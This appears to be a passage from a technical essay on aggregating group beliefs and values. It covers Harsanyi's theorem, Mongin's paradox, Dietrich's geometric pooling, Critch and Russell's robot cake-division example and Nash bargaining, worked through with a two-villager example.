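Harsanyi's 1955 theorem applies when every member and the group rank prospects by expected utility, all using the same probabilities, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Under the strong Pareto condition, the weights can all be positive.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little more than the arithmetic of lotteries. To apply it to Ana and Ben, we scale each person's utilities from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let W(a, b) be the group's utility for an outcome worth a to Ana and b to Ben, with W(0, 0) = 0.

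1. Compare two lotteries on a fair coin. One yields (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other yields (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Ana expects a/2 from either lottery and Ben expects b/2, so both are indifferent and the group must be too. It follows that W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

2. For both of them, the outcome (a, 0) is exactly as good as a lottery that yields (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. So W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0), and by the same reasoning W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1).

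3. Putting these together, W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) are the weights, and the proof doesn't determine how large they should be. The proof also doesn't assume that the group cares about totals. The concern for totals comes from expected utility theory, because the group has to average over heads and tails. Some people will object to step 1. If a and b are both 1, the group must be indifferent between a coin toss that makes both villagers happy or both miserable and one that always makes exactly one of them happy. Broome notes that preferences of this kind seem, at first sight, to deny the value of equality.

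### When the probabilities differ

Both steps rely on Ana and Ben agreeing about the odds. Suppose the village could buy an awning for Ana's shop. She would like it equally whether or not trains stop at the station, and Ben doesn't care about it. The village could promise her the awning if the station reopens, or it could promise it on a lottery draw that everyone agrees has an 80 per cent chance of success. Ana thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the station will reopen, so she is indifferent between the promises, and so is Ben. The group must therefore be indifferent too. If it gives any weight to what Ana wants, it must also assign a probability of 0.8 to the station reopening.

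But the same argument with a fishing rod that only Ben wants shows that the group's probability must be 0.2. The village can't hold one set of beliefs and also give weight to both people's preferences.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. They proved that if such a procedure adopts beliefs that everyone shares and always leads to Pareto-optimal choices, it must take the group's beliefs from one member, a dictator.

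Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) reaches a similar conclusion from one fixed set of preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms. His *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a sharp version for two people whose probabilities differ and whose utilities are not rescalings of each other. The weak Pareto condition forces the group to copy both the beliefs and the values of one of them, and the strong condition rules out even that. If the group copies Ana and she is indifferent between two prospects, the group must be indifferent too, but the strong condition requires it to side with Ben if he has a preference.

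In larger groups, one member must dictate the group's beliefs if nobody's utilities are a combination of the others', and one member must dictate its values if nobody's probabilities are a combination of the others'. Without this kind of independence, there can be better solutions. For example, if all the villagers had the same utilities, the group could satisfy the Pareto condition by using a linear pool of their probabilities.

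One solution is to let the group's utility for an outcome depend on which state of the world occurs. The village could then add up Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, which gives a total of 74 + 74 = 148 for the bridge and 110 for no bridge. This satisfies every version of the Pareto condition. In effect, the village weights Ana's utilities four times as heavily as Ben's if the station reopens, and a quarter as heavily if it stays closed.

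However, the village no longer has a definite belief about whether the station will reopen. Doubling the odds that it reopens and halving the group's utilities for that case would leave every choice unchanged. Mongin concludes that this avoids the paradox but also gives up Bayesianism. When he adds enough structure to identify the probabilities, there is again a belief dictator for any set of states in which the members' utilities differ enough.

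### Broome's results in the Bolker-Jeffrey theory

The awning argument uses a drum that can assign any odds to any prize. Jeffrey's theory has no such device, so Broome asked whether Harsanyi's theorem still holds within it.

He scales every value measure so that the certain event gets zero. For someone whose Q totals 1, the scaled measure, which we can call N, is Q − P. It is positive for events that are better than her average prospect and negative for those that are worse. An event is neutral for her if it is exactly as good as the certain event. Broome's first four assumptions are:

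1. Each member's preferences satisfy the Bolker-Jeffrey axioms.
2. So do the group's.
3. The group satisfies the strong Pareto condition.
4. For each member, there is a proposition that is neutral for everyone else but not for her.

He proves that under these assumptions

N(group) = e₁N₁ + … + eₙNₙ

where every e is a positive number. The table applies this formula to Ana and Ben, with each e set to 1 and with both of them thinking that a bridge is as likely as not. Three worlds are too few for Bolker's axioms, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic.

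| | Ana's N | Ben's N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and station | 0.158 | −0.084 | 0.074 |
| Bridge, no station | −0.084 | 0.158 | 0.074 |
| No bridge | −0.074 | −0.074 | −0.147 |

The sum is positive for the bridge and negative for no bridge. The group therefore prefers the bridge, whatever probability it gives the station.

The formula determines the group's value measure but does not determine most of its probabilities. Broome proves that the members and the group must agree on the probability of any proposition that is neutral for every member, but they may disagree about other propositions. If the changes permitted by Bolker's uniqueness theorem can give the members and the group the same P, dividing both sides of the formula by P expresses the group's utility as a sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Broome reports that the group's utility can take this form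 only if such agreement is possible.

To force agreement, he replaces the fourth assumption with two much stronger ones:

5. For each member and any proposition A, there is a proposition B that she finds exactly as good as A and that is neutral for everyone else.
6. Each member's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

Everyone, including the group, must then agree on the probability of every proposition, and the group's utility is the sum of suitably scaled individual utilities. Broome doubts the fifth and sixth assumptions. Nearly everyone ranks nuclear war near the bottom, but the fifth assumption requires something that is just as bad for one person and neutral for everyone else. On the sixth, he says it is hard to know what unlimited preferences are like, and that it would be a large coincidence if everyone had them.

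The counterexamples in his appendix show that neither assumption is enough alone. In both counterexamples, the worlds are the points on a line from 0 to 1. The first satisfies the fifth assumption but not the sixth. The two group members agree about all probabilities, and their utilities stay between −1 and 1.

| Part of the line | Both members' probability | One member's utility | The other member's utility | Group's probability | Group's utility |
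|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.250 | −1 | −1 | 0.250 | −1 |
| Second quarter | 0.250 | −1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Third quarter | 0.250 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 1 |
| Last quarter | 0.250 | 1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0 |

If a proposition is worth u₁ to one member and u₂ to the other, it is worth 2(u₁ + u₂)/(4 + u₁ − u₂) to the group. The group's value rises whenever either member's utility rises, so the group satisfies the Pareto condition. But no permitted change of scale turns this formula into a sum. The group also gives the last quarter a probability of 0.375, although both members give it 0.25. The group could have kept their probabilities and added their utilities, but the Pareto condition did not require this.

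The second example satisfies the sixth assumption but not the fifth. The members' utilities have no upper or lower limit, so each member's probabilities are unique. One member gives the upper half of the line a probability of 0.625, the other gives it 0.375, and the group gives it 0.5. If either member values a proposition above 1, the other does too, which means that nothing can be very good for one and neutral for the other. This alignment lets the group satisfy the Pareto condition even though the members disagree about the probabilities. But the group's utility cannot be a sum of theirs, whatever preferences the group has.

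These results matter for the proposal because Nesov's encoding belongs to the same theory. The encoding cannot cover people whose utilities are unlimited in both directions, but Broome's sixth assumption requires such utilities, so his theorem about agreement never applies to the people the encoding covers. His formula for N still applies to them, which is some encouragement for adding up value measures. But the village has this freedom only as long as nobody asks it to rank gambles like the one on the awning. Once the villagers have preferences about bets at undisputed odds, Mongin's argument applies.

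### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Most writers respond to the impossibility theorems by weakening the Pareto condition. Mongin argues for weakening it on grounds that don't depend on the theorems. Whoever chooses for the group should have reasons, and a bare preference is not a reason, so the chooser has to look at why the members prefer what they do. Ana and Ben want the bridge for opposite reasons, so their spurious unanimity gives the village no reason to build it or to refuse.

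Such cases are common. In Savage's theory, there are infinitely many whenever two people's probabilities differ and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose Ana thinks the station has a 0.60 probability of reopening and Ben thinks it is 0.55. The village can hold a festival, which Ana wants, or have a quiet summer, which Ben wants. One plan is to hold the festival if the station reopens and a draw from the drum with an 87 per cent chance also succeeds, and to have a quiet summer otherwise. Ana thinks the probability of both events is 0.522 and Ben thinks it is 0.479. Both prefer this plan to the reverse, in which the same events would lead to a quiet summer, because each thinks it makes their favourite outcome slightly more likely than not.

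An obvious remedy, which economists call the ex post approach, is to respect unanimous preferences about final outcomes but not about uncertain prospects. Broome points out that this approach isn't available in the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, which has no final outcomes.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) offers a different restriction and uses a duel to show why it is needed. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Both prefer to fight because each is at least 85 per cent sure he will win. At exactly 85 per cent, a duel is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to each of them.

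Gilboa and colleagues call an option a lottery if all the members agree on the probability of every event that affects its outcome. Their restricted Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The condition doesn't apply to the duel or the bridge. They prove that a group satisfies it if and only if the group's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probability measure is a linear combination of the members' measures. The weights on beliefs must sum to 1, but ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

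Surprisingly, a condition about shared beliefs also determines what happens to conflicting ones. The proof starts with an event to which every member gives a probability of one half. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent as well, so its probability is also one half. Gilboa and colleagues then use the fact that people can divide events as finely as they like to show that the group's probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for it. This property, called eventwise independence, again leads to a linear pool. For the utilities, they apply Harsanyi's theorem to the lotteries.

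With equal weights, Ana and Ben's village gives the station a probability of 0.5 and values the bridge at 50 with or without trains. It values having no bridge at 55, so it doesn't build one. In the similar case of two gentlemen who agree to a duel, Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the agreement cannot justify the duel, not that the duel would be wrong.

Even when members agree on a probability, it can mislead the group. Mongin describes an urn with a few white balls among many black ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and Ana and Ben each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then states the probability that they have drawn an even number of white balls between them. Both have drawn white. Each knows the total is even only if the other also drew white, so each says 0.1. The restricted condition requires the group to say 0.1 as well. But anyone who heard both answers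 could work out that both balls were white and the total was certainly even, and so could Ana and Ben if they told each other their probabilities.

### A group that also learns

In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) calls this kind of agreement indirectly spurious because the shared belief rests on conflicting beliefs. He also objects that the linear pool does not update by Bayes's rule, and he uses his version of the duel to show how this can reverse a group's decision.

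Both men value winning at 1 and not fighting at 0. The first man values losing at −5, while the second values it at 0 because he does not mind dying. The stronger man wins. If they are equally strong, the second man wins if he has a better weapon. The group's utility for each outcome is the average of the two men's utilities, so a win for the first man is worth 0.5 to the group and a win for the second is worth −2.

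| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed | Value of a duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Second man | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.700 | 0.85 |
| Group with linear pool of beliefs | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 | −0.75 |
| Group with geometric pool of beliefs | 0.504 | 0.122 | 0.374 | −0.74 |

Both men want to fight, but the group is against it under either pool. Then everyone learns that the second man doesn't have a better weapon.

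| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Value of a duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.944 | 0.056 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool, then update | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.08 |
| Update, then linear pool | 0.722 | 0.278 | −0.19 |
| Geometric pool, in either order | 0.805 | 0.195 | 0.01 |

Before the news, the group with a linear pool would plan to allow the duel if the weapons turned out to be equal. When they turn out to be equal, it pools the men's new beliefs and forbids the duel, so a group like this cannot stick to its own plans. The group with a geometric pool allows the duel, as it would have planned.

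Dietrich proves that this combination of rules is the only one that works. He assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and states, and that people can also face lotteries with agreed odds. There must be at least one state that every member considers possible, and the rule must still work if the members' beliefs change. The members and the group all maximise expected utility. He then imposes three conditions:

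- **Dynamic rationality:** when everyone learns that an event has occurred, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated on that event.
- **Minimal Pareto:** when all the members have exactly the same probability measure and are all indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.
- **Continuity:** if the members' preferences approach some limit, the group's preferences approach the corresponding limit.

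For any fixed set of individual utilities, a rule satisfies these conditions if and only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its beliefs are a geometric pool of the members' beliefs, with nonnegative belief weights that sum to 1. The utility weights could be zero or negative unless one strengthens the minimal Pareto condition. In an extension of the theorem, the weights may change when people's values change, but not when their beliefs do.

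The theorem doesn't hold when there are exactly two states. Any news that rules one out makes the other certain, and every pool then gives it a probability of 1. Every pool therefore meets the updating condition, so linear pooling of beliefs is also possible. If the village were unsure only about whether the station would reopen, Dietrich's result would give no reason to prefer either pool. If it were also unsure which firm made the lowest bid, there would be more than two states and the theorem would apply. With a single state there is no disagreement about facts, and the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's.

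Minimal Pareto applies only when people agree about everything, so it doesn't apply to the duel or the urn. It still rules out geometric pooling of utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben can each have a utility of 50 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 90 and the other 10. Both expect 50 either way, so they are indifferent. The geometric average of 90 and 10 is 30, so a group that pooled utilities geometrically would strictly prefer the certain option. Such a group could still update correctly, but Dietrich calls rules of this kind "radically non-Paretian".

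He also conjectures that a group can satisfy both his updating condition and the restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa and colleagues only if one member dictates the group's beliefs.

### Two markets and two rules

Later work supports linear pooling of utilities more firmly than any one rule for beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that choosing group beliefs is a question about knowledge and choosing group values is an ethical one, so one theorem need not answer both. They use events whose probabilities people nearly agree on even when their other beliefs differ. Ana and Ben, for example, may expect very different amounts of rain next month but both give about a 10 per cent chance that the fifth decimal place of the total is a 7. A Pareto condition that covers only gambles on such events makes the group's utility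 a weighted sum of its members' utilities and does not constrain its beliefs. A separate condition covers options with two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. If members maximise expected utility, this condition makes the group's beliefs a linear pool of theirs and does not constrain its values.

The conflict is also milder if people have ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers members who express a preference only when all the probabilities in their range support it. It shows that the Pareto condition then makes group utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and confines the group's beliefs to the overlap between the ranges of members whose values have positive weight. If Ana gave the station a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and Ben gave it one between 0.2 and 0.7, the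 group could use any range between 0.6 and 0.7. If their ranges did not overlap, the group would have to ignore one person's values. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reports that a weaker Pareto principle allows the group any probabilities formed by linear pooling from the members' ranges.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group that only approximately satisfies suitable Pareto conditions still combines its members' tastes and probabilities in an approximately linear way.

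Nesov suggested two markets of the same technical type. By Dietrich's theorem, a village that also wants to update by Bayes's rule must pool beliefs geometrically and utilities linearly. Either market would pool geometrically if its traders had constant absolute risk aversion, and linearly if they had logarithmic utility. Two such markets with the same traders would therefore not give the village both rules.

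A market can avoid this problem for beliefs if members bet on the news itself. Dietrich's rules depend only on the members' current preferences, and he notes that linear weights that vary with those preferences still break Bayes's rule unless one person has all the weight on beliefs. But if Ana and Ben had bet on the news, the payouts would adjust their weights as Raiffa proposed, and a linear pool could then update correctly. The village would have to keep those winnings out of the value market.

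The value market also prices Q, not utility, and each person's Q includes her beliefs. So even a linear pool of the villagers' Qs is not the linear pool of utilities that Harsanyi and Dietrich require, unless the villagers agree about the facts and use suitable scales.

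## Combining both measures and taking their ratio

To rank its options, the village has to divide its pooled Q by its pooled P. Demski thought this would work. In a comment on *Probability is real and value is complex*, he noted that Harsanyi's weighted sum suits people who share the same beliefs, and that Andrew Critch had shown that people with different beliefs cannot simply average their probabilities and utilities separately. Averaging the arrows, which carry P and Q together, "works fine, though, I believe", Demski wrote, adding that he hadn't worked it out in detail. Some short arithmetic shows that he was right for some comparisons but not for others.

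### Averaging the arrows

To average the arrows, the village applies a linear pool with the same weights to both measures. Each member's Q for an event A is her probability Pᵢ(A) times her desirability Uᵢ(A), so dividing the pooled Q by the pooled P gives

U(A) = (w₁P₁(A)U₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)Uₙ(A)) ÷ (w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A))

The group's desirability for A is therefore an average of the members' desirabilities, in which each member counts in proportion to her weight times her probability for A. If Ana and Ben have equal weights and Ana thinks A is five times as likely as Ben does, her view of how good A is for the village counts five times as much as his.

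If all members agree on A's probability and on B's, these extra factors cancel, and the group's desirability for each option is w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ. The group then prefers A to B whenever every member does. This also holds if the members agree only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The group also prefers A to B whenever the lowest desirability any member gives A is above the highest any member gives B, because an average lies within the range of the numbers averaged.

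The footbridge meets the condition. Ana and Ben both give it a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1.147, and averaging their arrows leaves both figures unchanged, so the village builds it. Under Gilboa and colleagues' rule, which averages beliefs and utilities separately, the bridge was worth 50 and no bridge was worth 55, so the village would not build it. The results differ because averaging the arrows gives each person more weight in valuing the outcome he or she expects. Ana has 80 per cent of the weight for a bridge with the station, and Ben has 80 per cent for a bridge without it. For Ana and Ben, this amounts to adding up their expected utilities, which Mongin thought meant giving up Bayesianism.

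### How an average can overrule everyone

Suppose the village will hold one summer event, and Ana and Ben expect it to choose different ones. Ana loves concerts and Ben hates them, but both slightly prefer a dance to a play.

| | Dance | Play | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's P | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Ana's desirability | 0.600 | 0.500 | 1.625 |
| Ana's Q | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.650 |
| Ben's P | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
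| Ben's desirability | 1.600 | 1.500 | 0.225 |
| Ben's Q | 0.160 | 0.750 | 0.090 |
| Average P | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Average Q | 0.230 | 0.400 | 0.370 |
| Group's desirability (average Q ÷ average P) | 0.767 | 1.333 | 0.925 |

The village ranks the play first and the dance last, although both villagers prefer the dance to the play. Ana's rating gets five sixths of the weight for the dance, because she thought the dance likely, and she rates both events low. Ben's rating gets five sixths of the weight for the play, and he rates both events high.

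Statisticians call this effect Simpson's paradox. Suppose surgery cures 30 per cent of severe cases and 80 per cent of mild ones, while a drug cures 25 per cent of severe cases and 75 per cent of mild ones. Surgery is better for both kinds of patient. But if five in six surgery patients are severe cases and five in six drug patients are mild ones, surgery cures 38 per cent of its patients overall and the drug cures 67 per cent. These cure rates are half the desirabilities in the table, with Ana in place of the severe cases and Ben in place of the mild ones. A doctor would compare the treatments separately for each kind of patient, and the village should likewise keep the mixture of opinions the same for every option.

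Ana and Ben disagree here only about what the village will choose and how much they like each event. Their guesses about what the village will choose can change its choice. If both treated the three events as equally likely and rescaled their utilities to average 1 again, the group's desirabilities would be 1.052 for the dance, 0.952 for the play and 0.996 for the concert, so the village would then hold the dance. One person's guesses about her own choice don't have this effect. When a commenter asked Demski how his traveller could put probabilities on her own actions, he replied that the probabilities could be anything without changing her decision.

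Adjusting the group's probabilities afterwards may not help. A geometric pool of the two Ps still gives the dance and the play equal probabilities, so the village still prefers the play because its Q is larger. If the village instead used the formula Broome derived, which adds each member's Q − P, the total would be −0.14 for the dance and 0.20 for the play. The village would then prefer the play whatever probabilities it adopted.

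A more direct repair is to divide first and average afterwards. The villagers' average desirability is then 1.1 for the dance and 1.0 for the play, and this method can never overrule a unanimous preference. But it gives up the additivity of P and Q, and the resulting preferences may not fit any P and Q. Suppose Ana values a dance at 1 and a play at 0, and Ben values them the other way round. If they hear that the event will be one or the other, each is five-sixths sure that it will be the one they like. The village then values a dance and a play at 0.5 each but "a dance or a play" at 0.83, while the averaging axiom requires 0.5.

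The average also depends on which of the equivalent pairs each villager uses. If everyone turned or stretched their diagrams in the same way, the averaged arrows would change in that way too, and the group's ranking would stay the same. But suppose Ana alone replaces her P with 2P − Q and keeps her Q. Her probabilities for the dance, play and concert become 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and her ranking of events does not change. The group's desirabilities become 0.575, 1.231 and 1.345, so the group now ranks the concert above the play.

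### Giving more say to whoever predicts well

Demski wanted a simpler way to think about agents that merge and then follow a joint plan. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies such plans. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

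If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow it. Such a robot gives everything to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, gives everything to Bob if her weight is below one third, and halves the cake if her weight is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie and the robot can choose either, but Critch and Russell show that every such policy leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

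They call a plan Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better for one person, by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for the other. The robot can choose between plans at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer fill a polygon. A Pareto-optimal plan lies on the polygon's outer edge, where it maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. Critch and Russell point out that the robot then acts as if a hidden coin had settled at the start whether Alice's beliefs and utilities or Bob's were the real ones. As observations come in, the robot updates its odds on the coin by Bayes's rule and chooses the action that maximises

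w₁ × P₁(observations) × EU₁ + w₂ × P₂(observations) × EU₂

where EU₁ and EU₂ are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities for the action, given what the robot has seen. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, against 20 for halving it and 3 for giving it to Bob. When Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, they always give the observations the same probability, so the weights never move and Harsanyi's fixed sum returns. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, sums up the result by saying that the agent has to favour whoever's beliefs were more accurate.

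Averaging the arrows gives the same result if everyone agrees on how likely the group is to take each option after an observation E. A member's say about an option A after E is proportional to wᵢPᵢ(A and E), which equals wᵢPᵢ(E) × Pᵢ(A | E). If everyone agrees, the last factor is the same for every member, so it cancels and leaves Critch and Russell's formula. Demski was therefore right about joint plans as long as nobody gains influence by guessing what the group will do. Critch and Russell rule that out by using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" notation, which treats the agent's past actions as settings imposed from outside and not as evidence. Without this precaution, news of a dance in the village in the hidden coin example would be evidence that the coin had picked Ana. A commenter on Demski's post suggested a similar change to the arrows, calculating P and Q from what happens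 if someone brings A about.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* restates a theorem that a group satisfying the Pareto condition can give all its members positive weight only if they have the same beliefs. The theorem doesn't apply to the robot's plan because the robot lets an outcome's value depend on the state of the world, as a village does when it adds up expected utilities. The robot values giving the cake to Alice more highly when the cake is red, although neither of its owners cares about the colour.

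Critch and Russell compare the plan to settling a bet. The two people must know each other's beliefs and still disagree, since otherwise Bob might take Alice's confidence as a reason to change his mind. They must also keep to the agreement after one of them has lost. Critch did this work mainly to help rival countries share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones, but a country that had lost most of its influence over a shared system might well want to leave.

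The agreement that supports the plan is also spurious in Mongin's sense. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, Alice's and Bob's expected utilities add up to 30 under the bet, compared with 40 if they halve the cake. Anyone who thinks the two colours are equally likely expects each of them to get 15 from the bet. Alice and Bob both choose it only because each expects to win and the other to lose. They may be entitled to bet, as any two people are. But the winner's extra weight comes from what they agreed beforehand, and the colour of the cake is no reason to think that Alice's enjoyment of cake matters more than Bob's.

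In the village, this weight would carry over to later decisions. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, forecast the station's reopening at 0.8 and 0.2, and it reopens, their weights become 80 and 20 per cent. Ana then has four times Ben's influence on the choice of a summer event, even though that choice has nothing to do with trains.

### Pooling both measures geometrically

With geometric pools, the villagers' guesses about the summer event do less damage. For a single world x, each Qᵢ(x) is Pᵢ(x)Uᵢ(x), so the pooled Q is proportional to the pooled P multiplied by U₁(x)^w₁ × … × Uₙ(x)^wₙ. Dividing Q by P removes all the probabilities and leaves

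U(x) = k × U₁(x)^w₁ × … × Uₙ(x)^wₙ

where k is the same for every world. The group's desirability for a world is therefore proportional to the geometric mean of its members' utilities. If everyone prefers one world to another, so does the group, however much they disagree about which is likelier.

Suppose the dance, the play and the concert are the only three worlds. With equal weights, Ana's and Ben's figures then give:

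| | Dance | Play | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool of P | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.472 |
| Geometric pool of Q | 0.335 | 0.296 | 0.369 |
| Group's desirability | 1.268 | 1.121 | 0.783 |

The dance now ranks above the play, as both villagers want. It also ranks above "no dance" (either a play or a concert), which has a desirability of 0.904. Ben agrees with this second ranking, but Ana would rather have no dance, because that probably means a concert.

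But suppose the village secretary had asked only whether to hold a dance, and had combined the play and the concert into one event before pooling.

| | Dance | No dance |
|---|---|---|
| Pool three events, then join two | 1.268 | 0.904 |
| Join two events, then pool | 0.889 | 1.037 |

The village would then decide against the dance, even though nobody's beliefs or values have changed. A geometric pool of probabilities also depends on how finely the village divides up the possibilities, as we saw with the pooling axioms, and here that choice reverses a decision. Linear pools of P and Q don't have this problem, because they add up the same way before and after the villagers join two events.

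### A band that might play the wrong music

The formula guarantees unanimity only for single worlds, but most real options cover many worlds. Suppose the village can hire a band through an agency that may send a brass band or a rock band. Ana expects a brass band and likes brass, while Ben expects a rock band and likes rock.

| | Brass band | Rock band | No band | Any band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
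| Ana's P | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Ana's desirability | 1.200 | 0.100 | 0.910 | 1.090 |
| Ben's P | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Ben's desirability | 0.100 | 1.200 | 0.910 | 1.090 |
| Group's desirability, linear pools | 1.090 | 1.090 | 0.910 | 1.090 |
| Group's desirability, geometric pools | 0.496 | 0.496 | 1.303 | 0.496 |

Both villagers want to hire a band, and linear pools give hiring one the same probability as the villagers do. Geometric pools reject the band by a wide margin, since either band would leave one villager very unhappy. The footbridge case has the same structure. The geometric mean of 90 and 10 is 30, well below the 55 for no bridge, so geometric pools would reject the bridge too.

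Mongin would not object to overruling the villagers in these two cases, because each villager is counting on a different result. But geometric pools can also overrule people who agree about all the facts. Suppose Ana and Ben both think the agency is equally likely to send a brass band or a rock band. Ana's utilities are 1.9 for brass, 0.3 for rock and 0.9 for no band, and Ben's are the same with brass and rock exchanged. Each of them gets an expected utility of 1.1 from hiring a band, so both prefer that to no band. But the geometric mean of 1.9 and 0.3 is about 0.75, so the pooled utility of either band is below the 0.9 for no band, and the village still refuses to hire one. The Pareto condition in Dietrich's theorem, which covers only people who share all their beliefs, rules out pooling utilities in this way.

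The decision also depends on where the villagers set the zero on their utility scales. If Ana and Ben each add 1 to all their utilities, their own preferences stay the same. But the geometric mean with the band is now that of 2.9 and 1.3, which is 1.94, and without the band it is 1.9, so the village hires the band.

### Nash bargaining

John Nash's theory of bargaining sets each person's zero at what she would get if the talks failed, multiplies everyone's expected gains over that point, and recommends the option with the largest product. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, describes this as maximising the expected logarithm of expected utility. The inner expectation covers uncertainty about the world, and the outer one covers uncertainty about which member of the group you are, as if you had to choose for the group before finding out.

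If Ana doubles all her utilities, the logarithm of her utility rises by the same amount for every option, so the choice doesn't change. Nash bargaining therefore needs no common unit for different people's utilities. Garrabrant points out that it still needs a zero and a weight for each person. In his version, the weight is the probability of turning out to be that person.

He also shows that a suitable choice of units makes this method agree with two rival views of fairness. In these units, everyone gets 1 from the option that Nash bargaining recommends, which is the one with the highest average logarithm of utility. Near 1, a logarithm rises at the same rate as the number itself, so if moving towards another option raised the average utility, it would raise the average logarithm too, which is impossible. The recommended option therefore maximises average utility. It also maximises the utility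 of whoever is worst off, because giving everyone more than 1 would raise the average above 1. If Alice and Bob have to divide the cake without betting on its colour, half a cake is worth 1 in these units and a whole one is worth 1.5. Halving it gives an average of 1, whereas giving it all to one person gives an average of 0.75 and leaves the other with nothing.

Pooling P and Q geometrically is close to Nash bargaining, but it multiplies within each world and then averages over the worlds, while Nash bargaining calculates each person's expected utility for an option and then multiplies. If failure to agree is worth 0 to both villagers, they build the bridge under Nash bargaining, because 74 × 74 is more than 55 × 55. Under geometric pooling they don't, because building it scores 30 and not building it scores 55.

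The village could close this gap by treating each option as a single event before pooling its members' measures. The group's desirability for an option would then be proportional to the geometric mean of the members' expected utilities for it, so the village would rank its options as Nash bargaining does and would never overrule a unanimous preference between two of them. But it would lose the detail inside each option. If the villagers joined "brass band" and "rock band" into "a band", they could not use their pooled measures to decide what to do after the agency announced which one it was sending.

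Nash bargaining can also favour the kind of bet that Critch and Russell describe. If getting no cake counts as zero and each person uses their own beliefs about the colour, the bet scores 27 × 27 = 729, while halving the cake scores 20 × 20 = 400. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Critch's agents as betting with shares of influence, and suggests replacing the weighted sum that his agent maximises with a geometric one. It also proposes letting people pay each other. In its example, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Without payments, Nash bargaining gives them 50 tokens each, because it ignores units, so a token's far greater value to Bob makes no difference. With payments, Bob takes all the tokens and gives Alice $500 million. A commenter objected that Alice would get the same amount if her tokens were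 worth as much as Bob's. The reply was that neither of them could obtain the money without the other's consent.

### Geometric rationality

In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) gives that name to a family of methods that tend to maximise a geometric average, including Nash bargaining and Kelly betting. A group that follows these methods may have preferences that no P and Q can represent. If Alice and Bob cannot cut the cake, giving it to either of them for certain scores 30 × 0 = 0, but tossing a fair coin for it scores 15 × 15 = 225. The group therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to either certain outcome. This breaks the averaging axiom, which requires "Alice gets it or Bob gets it" to be worth no more than the better of the two. A belief market and a value market could not represent this group's preferences, however well they worked.

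Garrabrant accepts this kind of consequence and rejects the independence axiom of expected utility theory. *unpacking geometric rationality* explains why with the example of a married couple deciding where to live. Suppose Boston is worth 4 to the husband and 2 to the wife, and Atlanta is worth 1 to him and 6 to her. Multiplying their values gives 8 for Boston and 6 for Atlanta, so they prefer Boston. Now suppose there is an even chance that they will move to San Francisco instead, which is worth 10 to him and 2 to her. With Boston as the fallback, he expects 7 and she expects 2, for a product of 14. With Atlanta as the fallback, he expects 5.5 and she expects 4, for a product of 22. They now prefer Atlanta, because his good prospects in San Francisco make it fair to favour her if the move falls through.

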